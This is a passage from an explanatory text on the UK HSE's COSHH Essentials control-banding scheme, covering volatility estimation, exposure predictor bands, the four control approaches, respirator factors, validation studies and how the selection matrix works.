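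Normal atmospheric pressure is 101,325 Pa, so air saturated with a vapour at 500 Pa contains about 0.5% vapour by volume, or nearly 5,000 ppm. That is about ten times the highest concentration the scheme allows for any vapour. Even a liquid of low volatility could exceed that concentration if it stood long enough in a sealed room, and the scheme relies on ventilation to keep the air far from saturation.

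To get from a boiling point to a vapour pressure, HSE uses this approximation:

ln P = −10.6 × (Tb/T − 1)

P is the vapour pressure in atmospheres, Tb the boiling point and T the process temperature, both in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273). The formula combines two older results. The Clausius–Clapeyron equation relates vapour pressure to temperature:

ln P = −(L/R) × (1/T − 1/Tb)

Here L is the heat needed to evaporate one mole of the liquid, and R is the gas constant, 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin. Under Trouton's rule, L divided by Tb is roughly 88 joules per mole per kelvin for most liquids. Substituting 88 × Tb for L and dividing 88 by R gives the factor of 10.6. At the boiling point, T equals Tb, so ln P is zero and P is one atmosphere, as it should be.

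If a data sheet gives the vapour pressure only at a different temperature from the task's, the user can solve the formula for a notional boiling point, then use that to calculate the vapour pressure at the task temperature.

### Toluene at 20 °C and 60 °C

Toluene, a common solvent in paints and adhesives, boils at 111 °C, or 384 K. At 20 °C (293 K), the boiling-point rule gives medium volatility because 111 lies between 50 and 150. In the formula, 384/293 is 1.311, so ln P is −3.29 and P is 0.037 atmospheres, or about 3,800 Pa, which is also in the medium band.

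At 60 °C (333 K) the boiling-point border for high volatility rises to 130 °C, so toluene moves from medium to high. By the formula, however, its volatility stays medium. The ratio 384/333 is 1.153, so ln P is −1.62 and P is 0.197 atmospheres, or about 20,000 Pa. Toluene's vapour pressure has risen fivefold but is still below 25,000 Pa.

The two methods conflict because their borders rise at different rates as the process temperature increases. With 25,000 Pa in the formula, the border rises by about 1.1 °C for each degree of process temperature, compared with 2 °C under the boiling-point rule. For low volatility, the border rises by 1.5 °C under the formula and 5 °C under the rule. The two methods nearly agree a little above room temperature, then differ more as the process gets hotter.

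| Process temperature | High at or below: rule | High at or below: pressure | Low at or above: rule | Low at or above: pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 50 °C | 59 °C | 150 °C | 167 °C |
| 30 °C | 70 °C | 70 °C | 200 °C | 182 °C |
| 60 °C | 130 °C | 104 °C | 350 °C | 227 °C |

For hot processes, the boiling-point rule is more cautious than the vapour-pressure cut-offs, sometimes by a wide margin. A liquid that boils at 300 °C has a calculated vapour pressure of about 50 Pa at 60 °C, a tenth of the cut-off for low volatility, but the rule classes it as medium volatility.

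For cold processes, the rule is more lenient than the vapour pressure ranges. It classes toluene at 10 °C as low volatility, although the calculated vapour pressure is about 2,300 Pa, well inside the medium range. HSE's chart starts at 20 °C, but its written rule also covers cooling.

The borders between volatility levels are conventions, so a liquid near one could reasonably be assigned to either level. The choice matters only if the next step treats the two levels differently.

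### The four exposure predictor bands

HSE's working party used professional judgement to sort the combinations into bands. It assumed that, under general ventilation, the airborne concentration in each band would be roughly ten times that in the band below.

| Amount of solid | Low dustiness | Medium dustiness | High dustiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grams | EP1 | EP1 | EP2 |
| Kilograms | EP2 | EP3 | EP3 |
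| Tonnes | EP2 | EP4 | EP4 |

| Amount of liquid | Low volatility | Medium volatility | High volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millilitres | EP1 | EP2 | EP2 |
| Litres | EP2 | EP3 | EP3 |
| Cubic metres | EP2 | EP3 | EP4 |

A tonne of pellets is in the same band as a kilogram of them. HSE's guide gives no reason beyond professional judgement, but a sensible one is that the amount matters only through the part that escapes into the air, and pellets that do not break up release almost nothing. Tipping a tonne of fine powder raises far more dust than tipping a sack of it, so the amount changes the band for fine powders.

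The assumption allows for some breakage. If 0.01% of a tonne of pellets has crumbled, the load contains 100 grams of dust. On its own, that much of a very dusty solid would be EP2, the same band as the pellets. If 0.1% has crumbled, the load contains a kilogram of dust, which would be EP3, so the table puts the pellets in too low a band.

The amount used affects the band even less for liquids. A solid of medium dustiness moves up three bands between grams and tonnes, but a liquid of medium volatility moves up only one between millilitres and cubic metres. This is probably partly because liquids evaporate from the surface, and a tank with a thousand times the volume of another of the same shape has only a hundred times the surface area.

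The tables also show when misjudging dustiness changes the band. Confusing medium with high dustiness changes it only for grams. Confusing low with medium makes no difference for grams, but shifts the band by one for kilograms and by two for tonnes. A firm that handles granules by the tonne should therefore check carefully whether they break up.

Whether a liquid is classed as medium or high volatility changes its band only when it is used in cubic metres. Litres of toluene at 60 °C are in EP3 whichever method the user follows, while cubic metres are in EP3 or EP4, depending on the method. Litres of acetone are also in EP3 at either volatility level. The level still matters for acetone because HSE, which had first thought general ventilation was enough for litres of a highly volatile liquid in hazard group A, later found that they need engineering control.

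### Tasks that last less than fifteen minutes

Neither table includes task duration. The Tough Lacquer Company takes two hours to add its citox, but would get the same band if it took twenty minutes or all day. HSE covered short tasks with a separate rule in the web tool. If the activity takes less than fifteen minutes a day in total, the control drops by one step, from containment to engineering control or from engineering control to general ventilation. The exposure predictor band stays the same, and a task that needs specialist advice gets no reduction.

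The first of HSE's two justifications is legal. Employers have to do what is reasonably practicable, and HSE's advisory committee judged that the full level of control was harder to justify by that standard for a brief task than for prolonged use.

The second is arithmetical. The scheme assumes that each step in control cuts exposure at least tenfold, so dropping a step could raise it tenfold. According to HSE's guide, 30 minutes at ten times an eight-hour limit, with no other exposure, is equivalent to 300 minutes at the limit, which is less than a shift. Fifteen minutes at that level is equivalent to 150 minutes at the limit, or just under a third of the permitted daily total. Exposure would reach the full daily total after 48 minutes.

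This reasoning works for harm that builds up with the total dose, but not for harm that depends on the peak concentration. Suppose a worker breathes 5,000 ppm of acetone for ten minutes and clean air for the rest of the shift. The eight-hour average is about 104 ppm, far below the legal limit of 500 ppm. The fifteen-minute average is about 3,300 ppm, more than twice the short-term limit of 1,500 ppm. The employer must still meet the short-term limit for acetone, but most substances have no legal limit, and for those the rule does not protect workers from a harmful peak.

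The calculation also holds only if the worker has no further exposure that day. If a worker does three different ten-minute tasks with the same solvent, an employer who assesses them one at a time could apply the reduction to each.

### Aerosols, solutions and volatile solids

Volatility measures how readily a liquid evaporates, but spray guns, fast-moving machinery and electroplating baths that give off gas put droplets into the air whether or not the liquid evaporates. Twenty litres of an oil that boils at 300 °C is in EP2 at room temperature, and stays in EP2 even when a machine turns it into a fine mist.

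HSE's guide says that aerosols greatly increase the potential for exposure and that their quantity is hard to estimate. It advises users to count all the substance in use as the amount. It also refers them to the advice sheets for particular tasks, such as spray painting. Where no sheet exists, it recommends a stricter control than the method gives but doesn't specify how much stricter.

American advice is more restrictive. ISHN's *NIOSH answers FAQs about Control banding*, with answers from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, lists open spraying and "hot" processes among the uses for which control banding is not yet suitable. HSE's temperature rule is meant to handle hot processes as long as the liquid stays below its boiling point.

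The propellant in a hand-held spray can is a gas, which would stop the assessment, so the user ignores it. The user then takes the lowest boiling point among the other ingredients and treats the amount as small, or as medium if the job uses several cans.

When a worker stirs a powder into a liquid, the user assesses the two materials separately until they are mixed. After that, dustiness no longer matters. HSE treats a solid dissolved or dispersed in water as a liquid of low volatility, probably because the water evaporates and leaves the solid behind. Water's boiling point of 100 °C would normally mean medium volatility, so this exception moves a few litres of solution from EP3 to EP2.

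For other mixtures, HSE has two rules that can conflict. The 1999 booklet tells users of a product with several ingredients to use the lowest boiling point. The 2017 guide tells users who make their own mixtures to use the volatility of the main solvent. If a cleaning fluid is mostly a solvent that boils at 120 °C, with a little of another that boils at 40 °C, its volatility at room temperature is high by the first rule and medium by the second. The booklet's rule is safer if the minor ingredient is the harmful one, because it will evaporate first.

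A few solids, such as iodine and naphthalene, give off vapour as well as dust. HSE tells users to work out the control for each and apply the stricter one. HSE thinks it unlikely that many solids have a vapour pressure above 500 Pa, so nearly all of them count as having low volatility at room temperature. Low volatility leads to the same band as low dustiness at every amount, so the vapour from these solids never requires a stricter control than the dust. Checking the vapour can change the result only for a solid that is heated or unusually volatile.

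### What the band leaves out

The exposure predictor band does not depend on room size. A litre of toluene that evaporates completely makes about 0.23 cubic metres of vapour. If the vapour spreads evenly, its concentration is roughly 4,500 ppm in a closed storeroom of 50 cubic metres and 45 ppm in a hall of 5,000 cubic metres. That is a difference of a factor of 100, or two bands.

The band also does not reflect how people work, such as whether they lean over an open drum and leave the lid off or pour slowly at arm's length. HSE covers these habits in its advice sheets, through training and supervision, and assumes good practice when it estimates exposure. The area over which a worker spreads the substance is missing too. Zalk and Nelson report that Tischer and colleagues found some solvent exposures above the predicted range in carpentry workshops and in work with adhesives, where the product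 covers a large surface.

These omissions are awkward because researchers had concentrated on just such factors. Zalk and Nelson cite Burstyn and Teschke's review of studies into what determines exposure at work. The studies looked at tasks, equipment, surroundings and existing controls, but paid little attention to the volume of product and even less to its physical properties. HSE based its bands on volume and physical properties because a small firm could find them out, but it had relatively little research to show how well they predict exposure.

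Kromhout, an occupational hygienist, objected that such generic tools ignore how much exposure varies between workers and places. According to Zalk and Nelson, he put the variation over an eight-hour shift at 3-fold to 4,000-fold, while the whole scale from EP1 to EP4 covers a factor of only about 1,000. Kromhout wanted firms to measure the air before they spent money on controls. Topping replied for HSE that measurement on that scale would be impossibly expensive, that nobody had the capacity to do it, and that the scheme erred on the side of caution.

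Topping was right about the cost, and the instructions do lean towards caution. A user in doubt picks the larger amount, the dustier description and the higher volatility. *Occupational hygiene risk assessment at light speed*, a study of the biopharmaceutical industry, notes that tests of the web tool have typically found it highly conservative, tending to overestimate exposure. But this caution only raises the estimate, without accounting for the difference between the storeroom and the hall. Some firms will therefore pay for controls they do not need, while workers elsewhere may still inhale too much of a substance.

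COSHH Essentials also leaves out the number of people exposed, but this omission is easier to defend. The target range is a concentration in the air each worker breathes, so air that is clean enough for one person is clean enough for fifty, unless the extra workers mean more open drums. The number of workers does affect how many people fall ill if a control fails and which task a firm should deal with first. Some other banding schemes count workers or how often they perform a task.

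HSE also leaves out the controls a firm already has, because the scheme is meant to work out which controls the task needs. If having an extractor lowered a firm's band, the firm might conclude from the result that it did not need one. Glocolor already owned an enclosed weighing bench with extraction when its safety manager assessed colbium. The result was still engineering control, and the manager arranged for an engineer to service and test the extractor.

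## What the four control approaches are assumed to achieve

The exposure predictor band reflects how much of a substance a task is likely to put into the air. The amount a worker breathes also depends on the controls around the task, which HSE sorts into four approaches, CA1 to CA4. CA1, CA2 and CA3 are increasingly strict ways of ventilating or enclosing the work. CA4 means the employer should consult an expert.

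### General ventilation

CA1 is a good standard of general ventilation combined with good working practices. The substance spreads into the room, where fresh air dilutes it. In its 1999 guidance sheet on general ventilation, HSE says open doors and windows are normally enough for a shop or office. A factory will normally need a powered fan or a system of ducts, with 5 to 15 air changes an hour. Fresh air should pass the worker before it passes the work, so that it carries dust or vapour away from the worker's face. A firm can filter dusty air and return it to the room, but HSE advises against recirculating vapours.

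If a litre of acetone evaporates every hour in a workshop of 200 cubic metres, it produces about 0.33 cubic metres of vapour an hour. Five air changes an hour bring in 1,000 cubic metres of fresh air, which dilutes the vapour to about 330 ppm if it mixes evenly. Fifteen air changes dilute it to about 110 ppm. Both concentrations are within the 50 to 500 ppm that HSE predicts for litre quantities of acetone under general ventilation.

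A worker who leans over the open container will breathe in a higher concentration of the chemical than the room average, so working practices matter as well. HSE tells firms to put lids back on containers immediately after use, deal with spills at once, and vacuum or wet-clean instead of using a dry brush or compressed air.

### Engineering control and containment

CA2, engineering control, removes the substance near its source, usually through local exhaust ventilation, in which a fan draws contaminated air into a hood and away through a duct. HSE includes both well-positioned open hoods and partial enclosures, such as fume cupboards and ventilated workbenches, in this approach. CA3, containment, fully encloses the process, as in a glove box, where the worker handles the material through gloves sealed into the wall. HSE still expects small leaks from such equipment.

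Vapour degreasing shows how engineering control and containment differ. Metal parts hang in a tank of hot solvent vapour, which condenses on them and washes off the grease. *Evaluation of COSHH Essentials for Vapor Degreasing and Bag Filling Operations* (Jones and Nicas, 2006) describes HSE's sheets for this task. Engineering control requires extraction slots along the tank's rim, cooling coils that condense the vapour before it escapes, and a hoist for the parts. Containment adds an automatic lid and an enclosed area with its own extraction where workers load and unload.

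Engineering control for filling bags with powder means a ventilated enclosure around the filling point, a hopper at floor level to catch spills, and a way to close the bag before it leaves the enclosure. HSE's containment sheets for kegs, packets and bulk containers add a seal between the filling head and the container.

### Expert advice

CA4 is a referral to an expert, not a stronger control than containment. HSE gives no reduction factor or predicted concentration for it because the result depends on what the expert recommends, which might be a safer substance, a better enclosure, or several controls together. HSE's sheets for CA4 cover general principles, health checks for asthma and dermatitis, urine tests for workers exposed to isocyanates, and air sampling.

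The Health and Safety Executive's *Exposure measurement* (2022) explains what an employer should expect from an air sampling survey. A consultant fits samplers near workers' breathing zones on a busy day, records the task and the controls in use, and compares the results with any exposure limit. Under a simple test, the employer complies with a limit if three measurements from workers with similar exposure are all below 10% of it. If the results fail this test, the consultant can take at least six measurements and analyse them statistically. A survey will probably last at least a day and could cost a few thousand pounds. The Health and Safety Executive stresses that measuring exposure does not replace controlling it.

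Referrals can be frequent. Bracker, Morse and Simcox (2009), in *Training Health and Safety Committees to Use Control Banding*, taught the scheme to people from 34 workplaces in Connecticut. An occupational hygienist later reviewed 30 tasks, ten of which were classed as CA4. Participants found the scheme most useful for chemicals of low or medium hazard, because the more hazardous ones so often led to a referral. A small firm that uses COSHH Essentials because it has no expert may therefore still need to find one.

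A referral does not always mean that the existing controls are inadequate. *Evaluation of the COSHH Essentials Model with a Mixture of Organic Chemicals* (Lee, Slaven and colleagues, 2011) examined an American paint factory where workers mixed solvents in closed vessels and then filled containers under general ventilation. The scheme gave CA4 because one solvent, toluene, may harm the unborn child, although toluene made up only 0.6% of the solvents in use. Workers' average exposure to the five solvents, measured over full shifts, was a quarter of the combined limit. The factory's own monitoring had already shown that no further vapour control was needed to meet the legal limits, although these are much less strict than the scheme's target of below 0.5 ppm for group D.

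### Tenfold and hundredfold reductions

HSE assumes that engineering control cuts exposure tenfold compared with general ventilation, and that containment cuts it a hundredfold. If all of a worker's exposure comes from one source, engineering control must therefore stop 90% of the substance that would otherwise reach the worker, and containment must stop 99%. HSE uses these reductions and the exposure predictor bands to predict the concentration in air for each combination of band and control approach.

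| Control approach | EP1 | EP2 | EP3 | EP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dust (mg/m³)** | | | | |
| General ventilation (CA1) | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.1 to 1 | 1 to 10 | above 10 |
| Engineering control (CA2) | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.1 to 1 | 1 to 10 |
| Containment (CA3) | below 0.001 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.1 to 1 |
| **Vapour (ppm)** | | | | |
| General ventilation (CA1) | below 5 | 5 to 50 | 50 to 500 | above 500 |
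| Engineering control (CA2) | below 0.5 | 0.5 to 5 | 5 to 50 | 5 to 500 |
| Containment (CA3) | below 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 5 | 0.5 to 5 |

For dusts, one step up in control offsets one step up in exposure band. A powder in EP4 under containment should therefore produce the same exposure, 0.1 to 1 mg/m³, as a powder in EP2 under general ventilation.

Vapours in EP4 do not follow this pattern. Tenfold and hundredfold reductions from above 500 ppm would give above 50 ppm and above 5 ppm. HSE instead predicts 5 to 500 ppm under engineering control and 0.5 to 5 ppm under containment. It thus assumes that containment keeps the air as clean around cubic metres of a highly volatile solvent as around litres of it. HSE gives no reason. Perhaps its experts expected firms to move such large volumes through closed pipes, which leak less than equipment that workers open for every batch.

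HSE's working party based the predictions on its professional judgement. HSE then refined them against published measurements or, where there were none, relied on extensive peer review. Zalk and Nelson report that Maidment found good data extremely hard to obtain, partly because several controls often seemed to be in use at once. Kromhout objected that expert review was no substitute for rigorous published tests before the scheme's release.

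HSE describes many of the assumed reductions as precautionary, but in 2017 it was still validating its predictions for containment. The hundredfold reduction is also sensitive to brief lapses. Suppose an enclosure cuts exposure a hundredfold while closed, but a worker opens it for five minutes of an eight-hour shift and is exposed at the general ventilation level during that time. Those five minutes add about as much exposure as the rest of the shift, so the overall reduction is roughly fiftyfold.

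### Control guidance sheets

A table entry such as "engineering control" is too general for a manager to know what to buy, but HSE's control guidance sheets give those details for particular tasks. The user finds the sheet's number by looking up the control approach, task and amount in an index. If no sheet covers the task, the user can use a general one on local exhaust ventilation or containment.

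By 2008 there were about 300 sheets, most with the same layout. A drawing shows the equipment, and short instructions cover its design, maintenance, testing and cleaning. Other headings cover protective equipment, training and supervision, and there is a checklist for employees on how to use the controls.

Much of the advice covers what to do after buying the equipment. In the 1999 sheet on general ventilation, HSE tells employers to get the system's design performance from the supplier, inspect the system at least once a week, have it tested against that performance, and keep the records for at least five years. Workers should check that the fan is running and stop work if they think there is a problem. HSE tells firms to follow every point, because a fan with a blocked duct will not reduce exposure as much as the scheme assumes.

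Two control approaches can share the same guidance sheet. HSE's index lists one sheet for tablet presses under both engineering control and containment, although HSE assumes that containment is ten times as effective. Some of the people Bracker and colleagues trained had trouble finding sheets online, and some industries had no sheets.

### Respirators

HSE calls respirators "the last line of defence". A respirator leaves the substance in the air and protects only the person who wears it, and only while it fits and its filter works. HSE's general ventilation sheet therefore says routine tasks shouldn't need one. Respirators are more likely to be needed for short, dirty jobs such as cleaning up a spill or emptying a dust extractor's waste bin.

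Every type of respirator has an assigned protection factor. A factor of 10 means that the wearer should breathe no more than a tenth of the concentration outside the mask. In its 2017 guide, HSE selects the factor from the same information it uses to select the control approach. The three entries in each cell below are for low, medium and high dustiness or volatility.

| Hazard group | Small amount | Medium amount | Large amount |
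|---|---|---|---|
| A | none, none, none | none, 4, 10 | 4, 10, 20 |
| B | none, 4, 4 | none, 10, 20 | 10, 20, 40 |
| C | none, 4, 4 | 10, 10, 20 | 20, 20, 40 |
| D and E | 10, 20, 40 | 20, 40, 40 | 20, 40, 2,000 |

The factor for litres of acetone at medium volatility is 4, even though general ventilation should be enough for routine work. The table therefore makes most sense as a guide to choosing a respirator once a job is known to need one. Groups D and E have the same factors, but a firm that uses a group E substance still has to consult an expert. The highest factor, 2,000, usually means breathing apparatus with its own air supply.

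Lee and colleagues studied a paint factory that used respirators alongside other controls in its bucket-washing area. A machine washed large buckets with solvent, and workers then finished them by hand inside a ventilated walk-in hood, wearing half-masks with a protection factor of 10. Lee and colleagues estimated that a worker's exposure had a 24% chance of exceeding the combined limit for the solvents without the mask's protection, and a less than 2% chance with it.

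That calculation assumes that workers keep their respirators on. A worker who takes off a respirator with a protection factor of 40 for a tenth of the job cuts total exposure only about eightfold.

### Comparison with workplace measurements

In their German study, Tischer and colleagues (2003) used 958 workplace measurements, 732 for liquids and 226 for solids. Zalk and Nelson report that most came from field studies by Germany's federal institute for occupational safety and health. More than 95% of the measurements came from samplers that workers wore, usually for one to four hours during a particular task. Most measurements fell within the predicted ranges.

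However, Jones and Nicas report that 5% to 22% of samples were too high when workers handled small amounts of varnish, solvent or adhesive under general ventilation, and 5% to 7% were too high when they handled certain powders under local extraction. Tischer and colleagues had few measurements for tasks using millilitres or tonnes, so their results support the predictions mainly for medium amounts.

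Jones and Nicas tested the scheme's advice as a whole and got much worse results. They used reports by the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) from 1981 to 2002, covering vapour degreasing at 34 workplaces and bag filling at 22. For each air sample, they worked out which control the scheme would recommend and compared the concentration with the top of the substance's target range. Where extraction or containment was in place, 78% of the degreasing samples (139 of 179) and 48% of the bag-filling samples (76 of 159) were above the range.

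The degreasing figure exaggerates the scheme's failure, because 105 of the 139 high samples came from tanks with slot extraction for which the scheme would have recommended expert advice. That leaves 62 samples, of which 34 were too high:

- 30 of 38 samples from tanks with slot extraction where the scheme recommended engineering control;
- 4 of 24 samples from tanks with containment where the scheme recommended expert advice.

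Many of the extractors may also have worked badly. The NIOSH reports recorded an acceptable air speed at the hood in only two of the 13 degreasing workplaces known to have local extraction. The study's results therefore reflect extraction as firms ran it more than well-maintained equipment, but a worker's exposure at the tank depends on how the extractor actually performs.

Jones and Nicas also found errors in the other direction. Of 167 degreasing samples from tanks without extraction, 102 were already within or below the target range, although the scheme called for further control. These tanks probably had cooling coils, which provide some control.

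Kimbrough, Oestenstad and Beasley (2020), in *Evaluation of the exposure prediction component*, compared the scheme's predictions with 757 measurements from 94 groups of workers, again using NIOSH reports. Most of the measurements were of low concentrations of vapour, which the scheme greatly overestimated. The error seemed to grow with the levels the user entered, which Kimbrough and colleagues attributed partly to the tenfold steps and the way the scheme bands volatility. A sample with so many low exposures was likely to show overestimates, because the scheme never predicts less than 50 ppm for litres of a volatile solvent under general ventilation. The study therefore provides little evidence about how the scheme performs for tasks with high exposure.

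### Errors in both directions

The scheme can overestimate both how much a task releases and how well a control works. Suppose two workshops use litres of the same solvent, which has medium volatility and belongs to hazard group B. The scheme predicts a concentration of 50 to 500 ppm under general ventilation. The target range is 5 to 50 ppm, so both workshops need engineering control, which should bring the concentration down to that range.

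In one workshop, workers keep the containers closed and the air contains only 10 ppm of solvent. The owner buys an extractor that isn't needed to meet the scheme's target. In the other, workers spread the solvent over large surfaces and the air contains 400 ppm. The owner buys the same extractor but puts the hood in the wrong place, so it halves the exposure instead of cutting it tenfold. That leaves 200 ppm in the air, four times the top of the target range.

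Neither owner would discover the error from the control approach alone. Jones and Nicas therefore wanted HSE to show users the target ranges and explain how to check a control's performance. They argue that checking the airflow through a hood is not enough, because it does not show how much of the substance the hood catches. Measuring the substance in the air could save the first owner the cost of an extractor and show the second that the hood was failing, although a professional survey might be expensive for a small firm.

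Jones and Nicas also proposed a study in which small-business owners and a trained hygienist would separately apply the scheme to the same tasks. Researchers would take air measurements before and after any changes. This would show whether owners choose the same controls as the hygienist and how much those controls reduce exposure in the same workplace.

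## How the matrix turns two bands into one control approach

Choosing a control means comparing the hazard group's target range with the concentrations predicted for the task's exposure predictor band. HSE's 1999 booklet gives only the results of these comparisons, while the 2017 guide shows how they are made.

### The selection rule

HSE's rule starts with the mildest control. If the predicted concentration under general ventilation (CA1) is within or below the target range, general ventilation is enough. Otherwise the user checks engineering control (CA2) and then containment (CA3). If the predicted concentration is still too high under containment, the user needs expert advice (CA4).

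HSE's guide works through an example for a solid in group B, where the target range is 0.1 to 1 mg/m³:

- A few grams of a fine powder are in EP2. The predicted concentration under general ventilation is 0.1 to 1 mg/m³, so CA1 is adequate.
- Kilograms of a granular solid are in EP3. General ventilation would leave 1 to 10 mg/m³, which is too much, but engineering control brings this down to 0.1 to 1 mg/m³.
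- Tonnes of the granular solid are in EP4. Engineering control would leave 1 to 10 mg/m³, so the firm needs containment.

In all three cases the predicted range under the chosen control is the same as the target range, so any safety margin has to come from the target range itself or from cautious inputs. With grams of the granular solid (EP1), the predicted concentration is ten times lower than the target range, but the result is still CA1, so the user can't tell that there is room for error.

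### The look-up table

The 1999 table omits the exposure predictor bands, so the user looks up the amount and the dustiness or volatility directly. Each number in the table stands for a control approach.

| Group and amount | Low dustiness or volatility | Medium volatility | Medium dustiness | High dustiness or volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, small | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
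| A, large | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B, small | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, medium | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B, large | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| C, small | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C, medium | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C, large | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| D, small | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| D, medium | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| D, large | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| E, any amount | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Solids and liquids share the low and high columns because they fall into the same exposure predictor bands at those levels. They have separate medium columns because their bands differ there.

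The matrix has 48 cells for groups A to D. General ventilation is enough in 17 of them, engineering control is needed in 13, containment in nine and expert advice in nine. A substance in group A never needs more than engineering control, and one in group B never needs expert advice. In group D, any medium or large amount needs expert advice unless the dustiness or volatility is low.

### Adding the bands

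The user can work out almost all of these 48 results by adding and subtracting steps instead of multiplying and dividing concentrations. Each step from group A to group D lowers the top of the target range tenfold. Each step from EP1 to EP4 raises the predicted concentration tenfold, and each step from CA1 to CA3 lowers it tenfold. The steps can be added and subtracted because each tenfold change is one unit on a base-10 logarithmic scale.

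Number the groups A to D from 1 to 4 and call that number *g*. Let *b* be the number of the exposure predictor band and *a* the number of the control approach. For dusts, in mg/m³:

- the top of the target range is 10^(2 − g), which gives 10 for group A and 0.01 for group D;
- the top of the predicted range is 10^(b − a − 1), which gives 0.1 for EP1 under general ventilation.

The control is adequate if the predicted figure is no higher than the target, so b − a − 1 must be no more than 2 − g. Rearranging this gives a ≥ g + b − 3, and the mildest adequate control is therefore:

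**control approach = hazard group + exposure predictor band − 3**

Results below 1 become 1, and results above 4 become 4. The formula is the same for vapours because the factor of five in their concentrations appears on both sides and cancels. The derivation assumes that EP4, which has no upper limit under general ventilation, spans a tenfold range like the other bands.

The control approach leaves out some of the information in the sum. For group A and EP1 the sum is −1, two steps below general ventilation, so the air should be a hundred times cleaner than the target range requires. For group D and EP3 it is 4, so containment would leave up to ten times too much of the substance in the air. For group D and EP4 it is 5, and containment would leave up to a hundred times too much. The user gets CA4 in both group D cases, although the second is a much harder problem for the expert.

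The formula also treats a step in hazard as equal to a step in exposure. It gives control approach 2, engineering control, for kilograms of granules in group B, grams of fine powder in group C and grams of pellets in group D. This equivalence is accurate only to the extent that each step is a tenfold change. Scheffers and colleagues found a clear difference in average vapour limits in only one of four pairs of neighbouring hazard groups, so for vapours a step in hazard may be much less than tenfold.

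### Where the published table is stricter

The formula matches 46 of the 48 cells. In the other two, the published control is one step stricter:

- For a medium amount of a group A substance with high dustiness or volatility, the formula gives CA1 and the table CA2.
- For a large amount of a medium-volatility liquid in group C, the formula gives CA3 and the table CA4.

The group A exception comes from the later tests, which showed that litres of highly volatile liquid need engineering control. Dusty powders share a column with these liquids, so a firm that handles kilograms of a fine powder in group A seems to need an extractor because of a finding about liquids. HSE describes the group C exception only as precautionary.

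HSE's guide also contains a table that HSE derived from the predicted concentrations. The guide lists three differences between this table and the published version, but a cell-by-cell comparison with the 1999 table shows five. The published control is stricter in all five.

| Case | HSE's derived table | Formula | Published table | Listed by HSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, litres, high volatility | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
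| A, kilograms, high dustiness | 1 | 1 | 2 | No |
| B, cubic metres, high volatility | 2 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| C, cubic metres, medium volatility | 3 | 3 | 4 | Yes |
| C, cubic metres, high volatility | 3 | 4 | 4 | No |

The formula and HSE's derived table differ only for cubic metres of highly volatile liquid, where HSE's predicted concentrations depart from the tenfold pattern. For group B, the derived table also does not follow HSE's selection rule. The predicted concentration under engineering control is 5 to 500 ppm, which extends above the target range of 5 to 50 ppm, so the rule requires containment. HSE published this stricter result but calls it precautionary.

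For group C, the rule gives containment, because the predicted 0.5 to 5 ppm is exactly the target range. The published table instead gives expert advice as the control approach, as regular tenfold steps would. The working party may have used regular steps to fill in the original table, and the irregular figures for vapours may have come from somewhere else, but HSE doesn't explain the mismatch. This matters little to the small firms the scheme was meant for, because they seldom handle volatile solvents by the cubic metre.

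### Why group E's row never changes

Group E has no target range, so no predicted concentration can pass the test and the rule always selects CA4. The 1999 booklet tells anyone with a group E substance to skip the questions about amount, dustiness and volatility, so a gram of a carcinogen in pellets gets the same result as a tonne of it in fine powder.

*Review and Improvement of Chemical Hazard Risk Management*, a Korean study, describes group E as having an exposure standard of "0". The formula can't include such a group because each step in control divides the concentration by ten, which never brings it to zero. The study's own scheme was also meant to place substances with exposure limits, and no substance has a limit of zero. The scheme's top band therefore has a value one tenth of the band below, which makes the amount in use matter again.

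*Managing Nanomaterials in the Workplace by Using the Control Banding Approach* uses a matrix with five levels of control. Its two least hazardous bands give the same results as the formula. In its most hazardous band, the lowest exposure leads to full containment, and every higher exposure adds a specialist's review. A laboratory with a trace of a very hazardous material can therefore act without waiting for a specialist, but only if containment is enough for that material.

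Under HSE's constant row for group E, a firm needs a specialist even if it uses only a small amount of the substance. Exposure still affects the risk from a carcinogen, so a firm that cuts its use from kilograms to grams has probably made its workers safer, but it will still need a specialist.

### Jumps at the edges of bands

Exposure can rise gradually, but the controls change in steps. A large change in the task may not affect the control approach if exposure stays within the same band, while a small change that crosses a band boundary can move the approach by one or more steps.

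Moving from one amount band to the next can raise the control approach by two steps. A granular solid in group C needs general ventilation when used in grams but containment when used in kilograms, because its exposure band rises from EP1 to EP3. A firm that weighs out 700 grams at a time could read its amount as small or medium, and so arrive at either control. HSE advises choosing the larger amount when in doubt, which here means containment.

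Doubts about more than one input can add up. Suppose the same firm has a solid that might count as pellets or granules, and an amount that might be small or medium. Choosing the lower band for both gives CA1, while choosing the higher band for both gives CA3, which is assumed to be 100 times as strong a control.

The largest jumps come from the rules for mixtures. A firm using litres of a medium-volatility solvent in group A needs only general ventilation, even if it adds 0.04% of a group D ingredient. At 0.05%, the whole mixture moves to group D and the firm needs an expert.

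A rough calculation suggests the jump is too big. General ventilation should keep the solvent vapour at or below 500 ppm. If the ingredient evaporates in proportion to its share of the mixture, an ingredient at 0.05% would reach at most 0.25 ppm, which is under group D's ceiling of 0.5 ppm. At 0.6%, the share of toluene in the paint factory that Lee and colleagues studied, it would reach 3 ppm, which engineering control should reduce to 0.3 ppm. The threshold is a reasonable point to start taking the ingredient into account, but above it the table treats the whole mixture as if it were that ingredient. An ingredient that evaporates much faster than the solvent would need more control than this estimate implies.

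The exception for the asthma code H334 has a similar threshold. Litres of a low-volatility mixture containing 0.4% of an H334 ingredient can need only general ventilation. At 0.5%, the exception no longer applies, and the ordinary rule for group E calls for expert advice.

### Citox in a heated reactor

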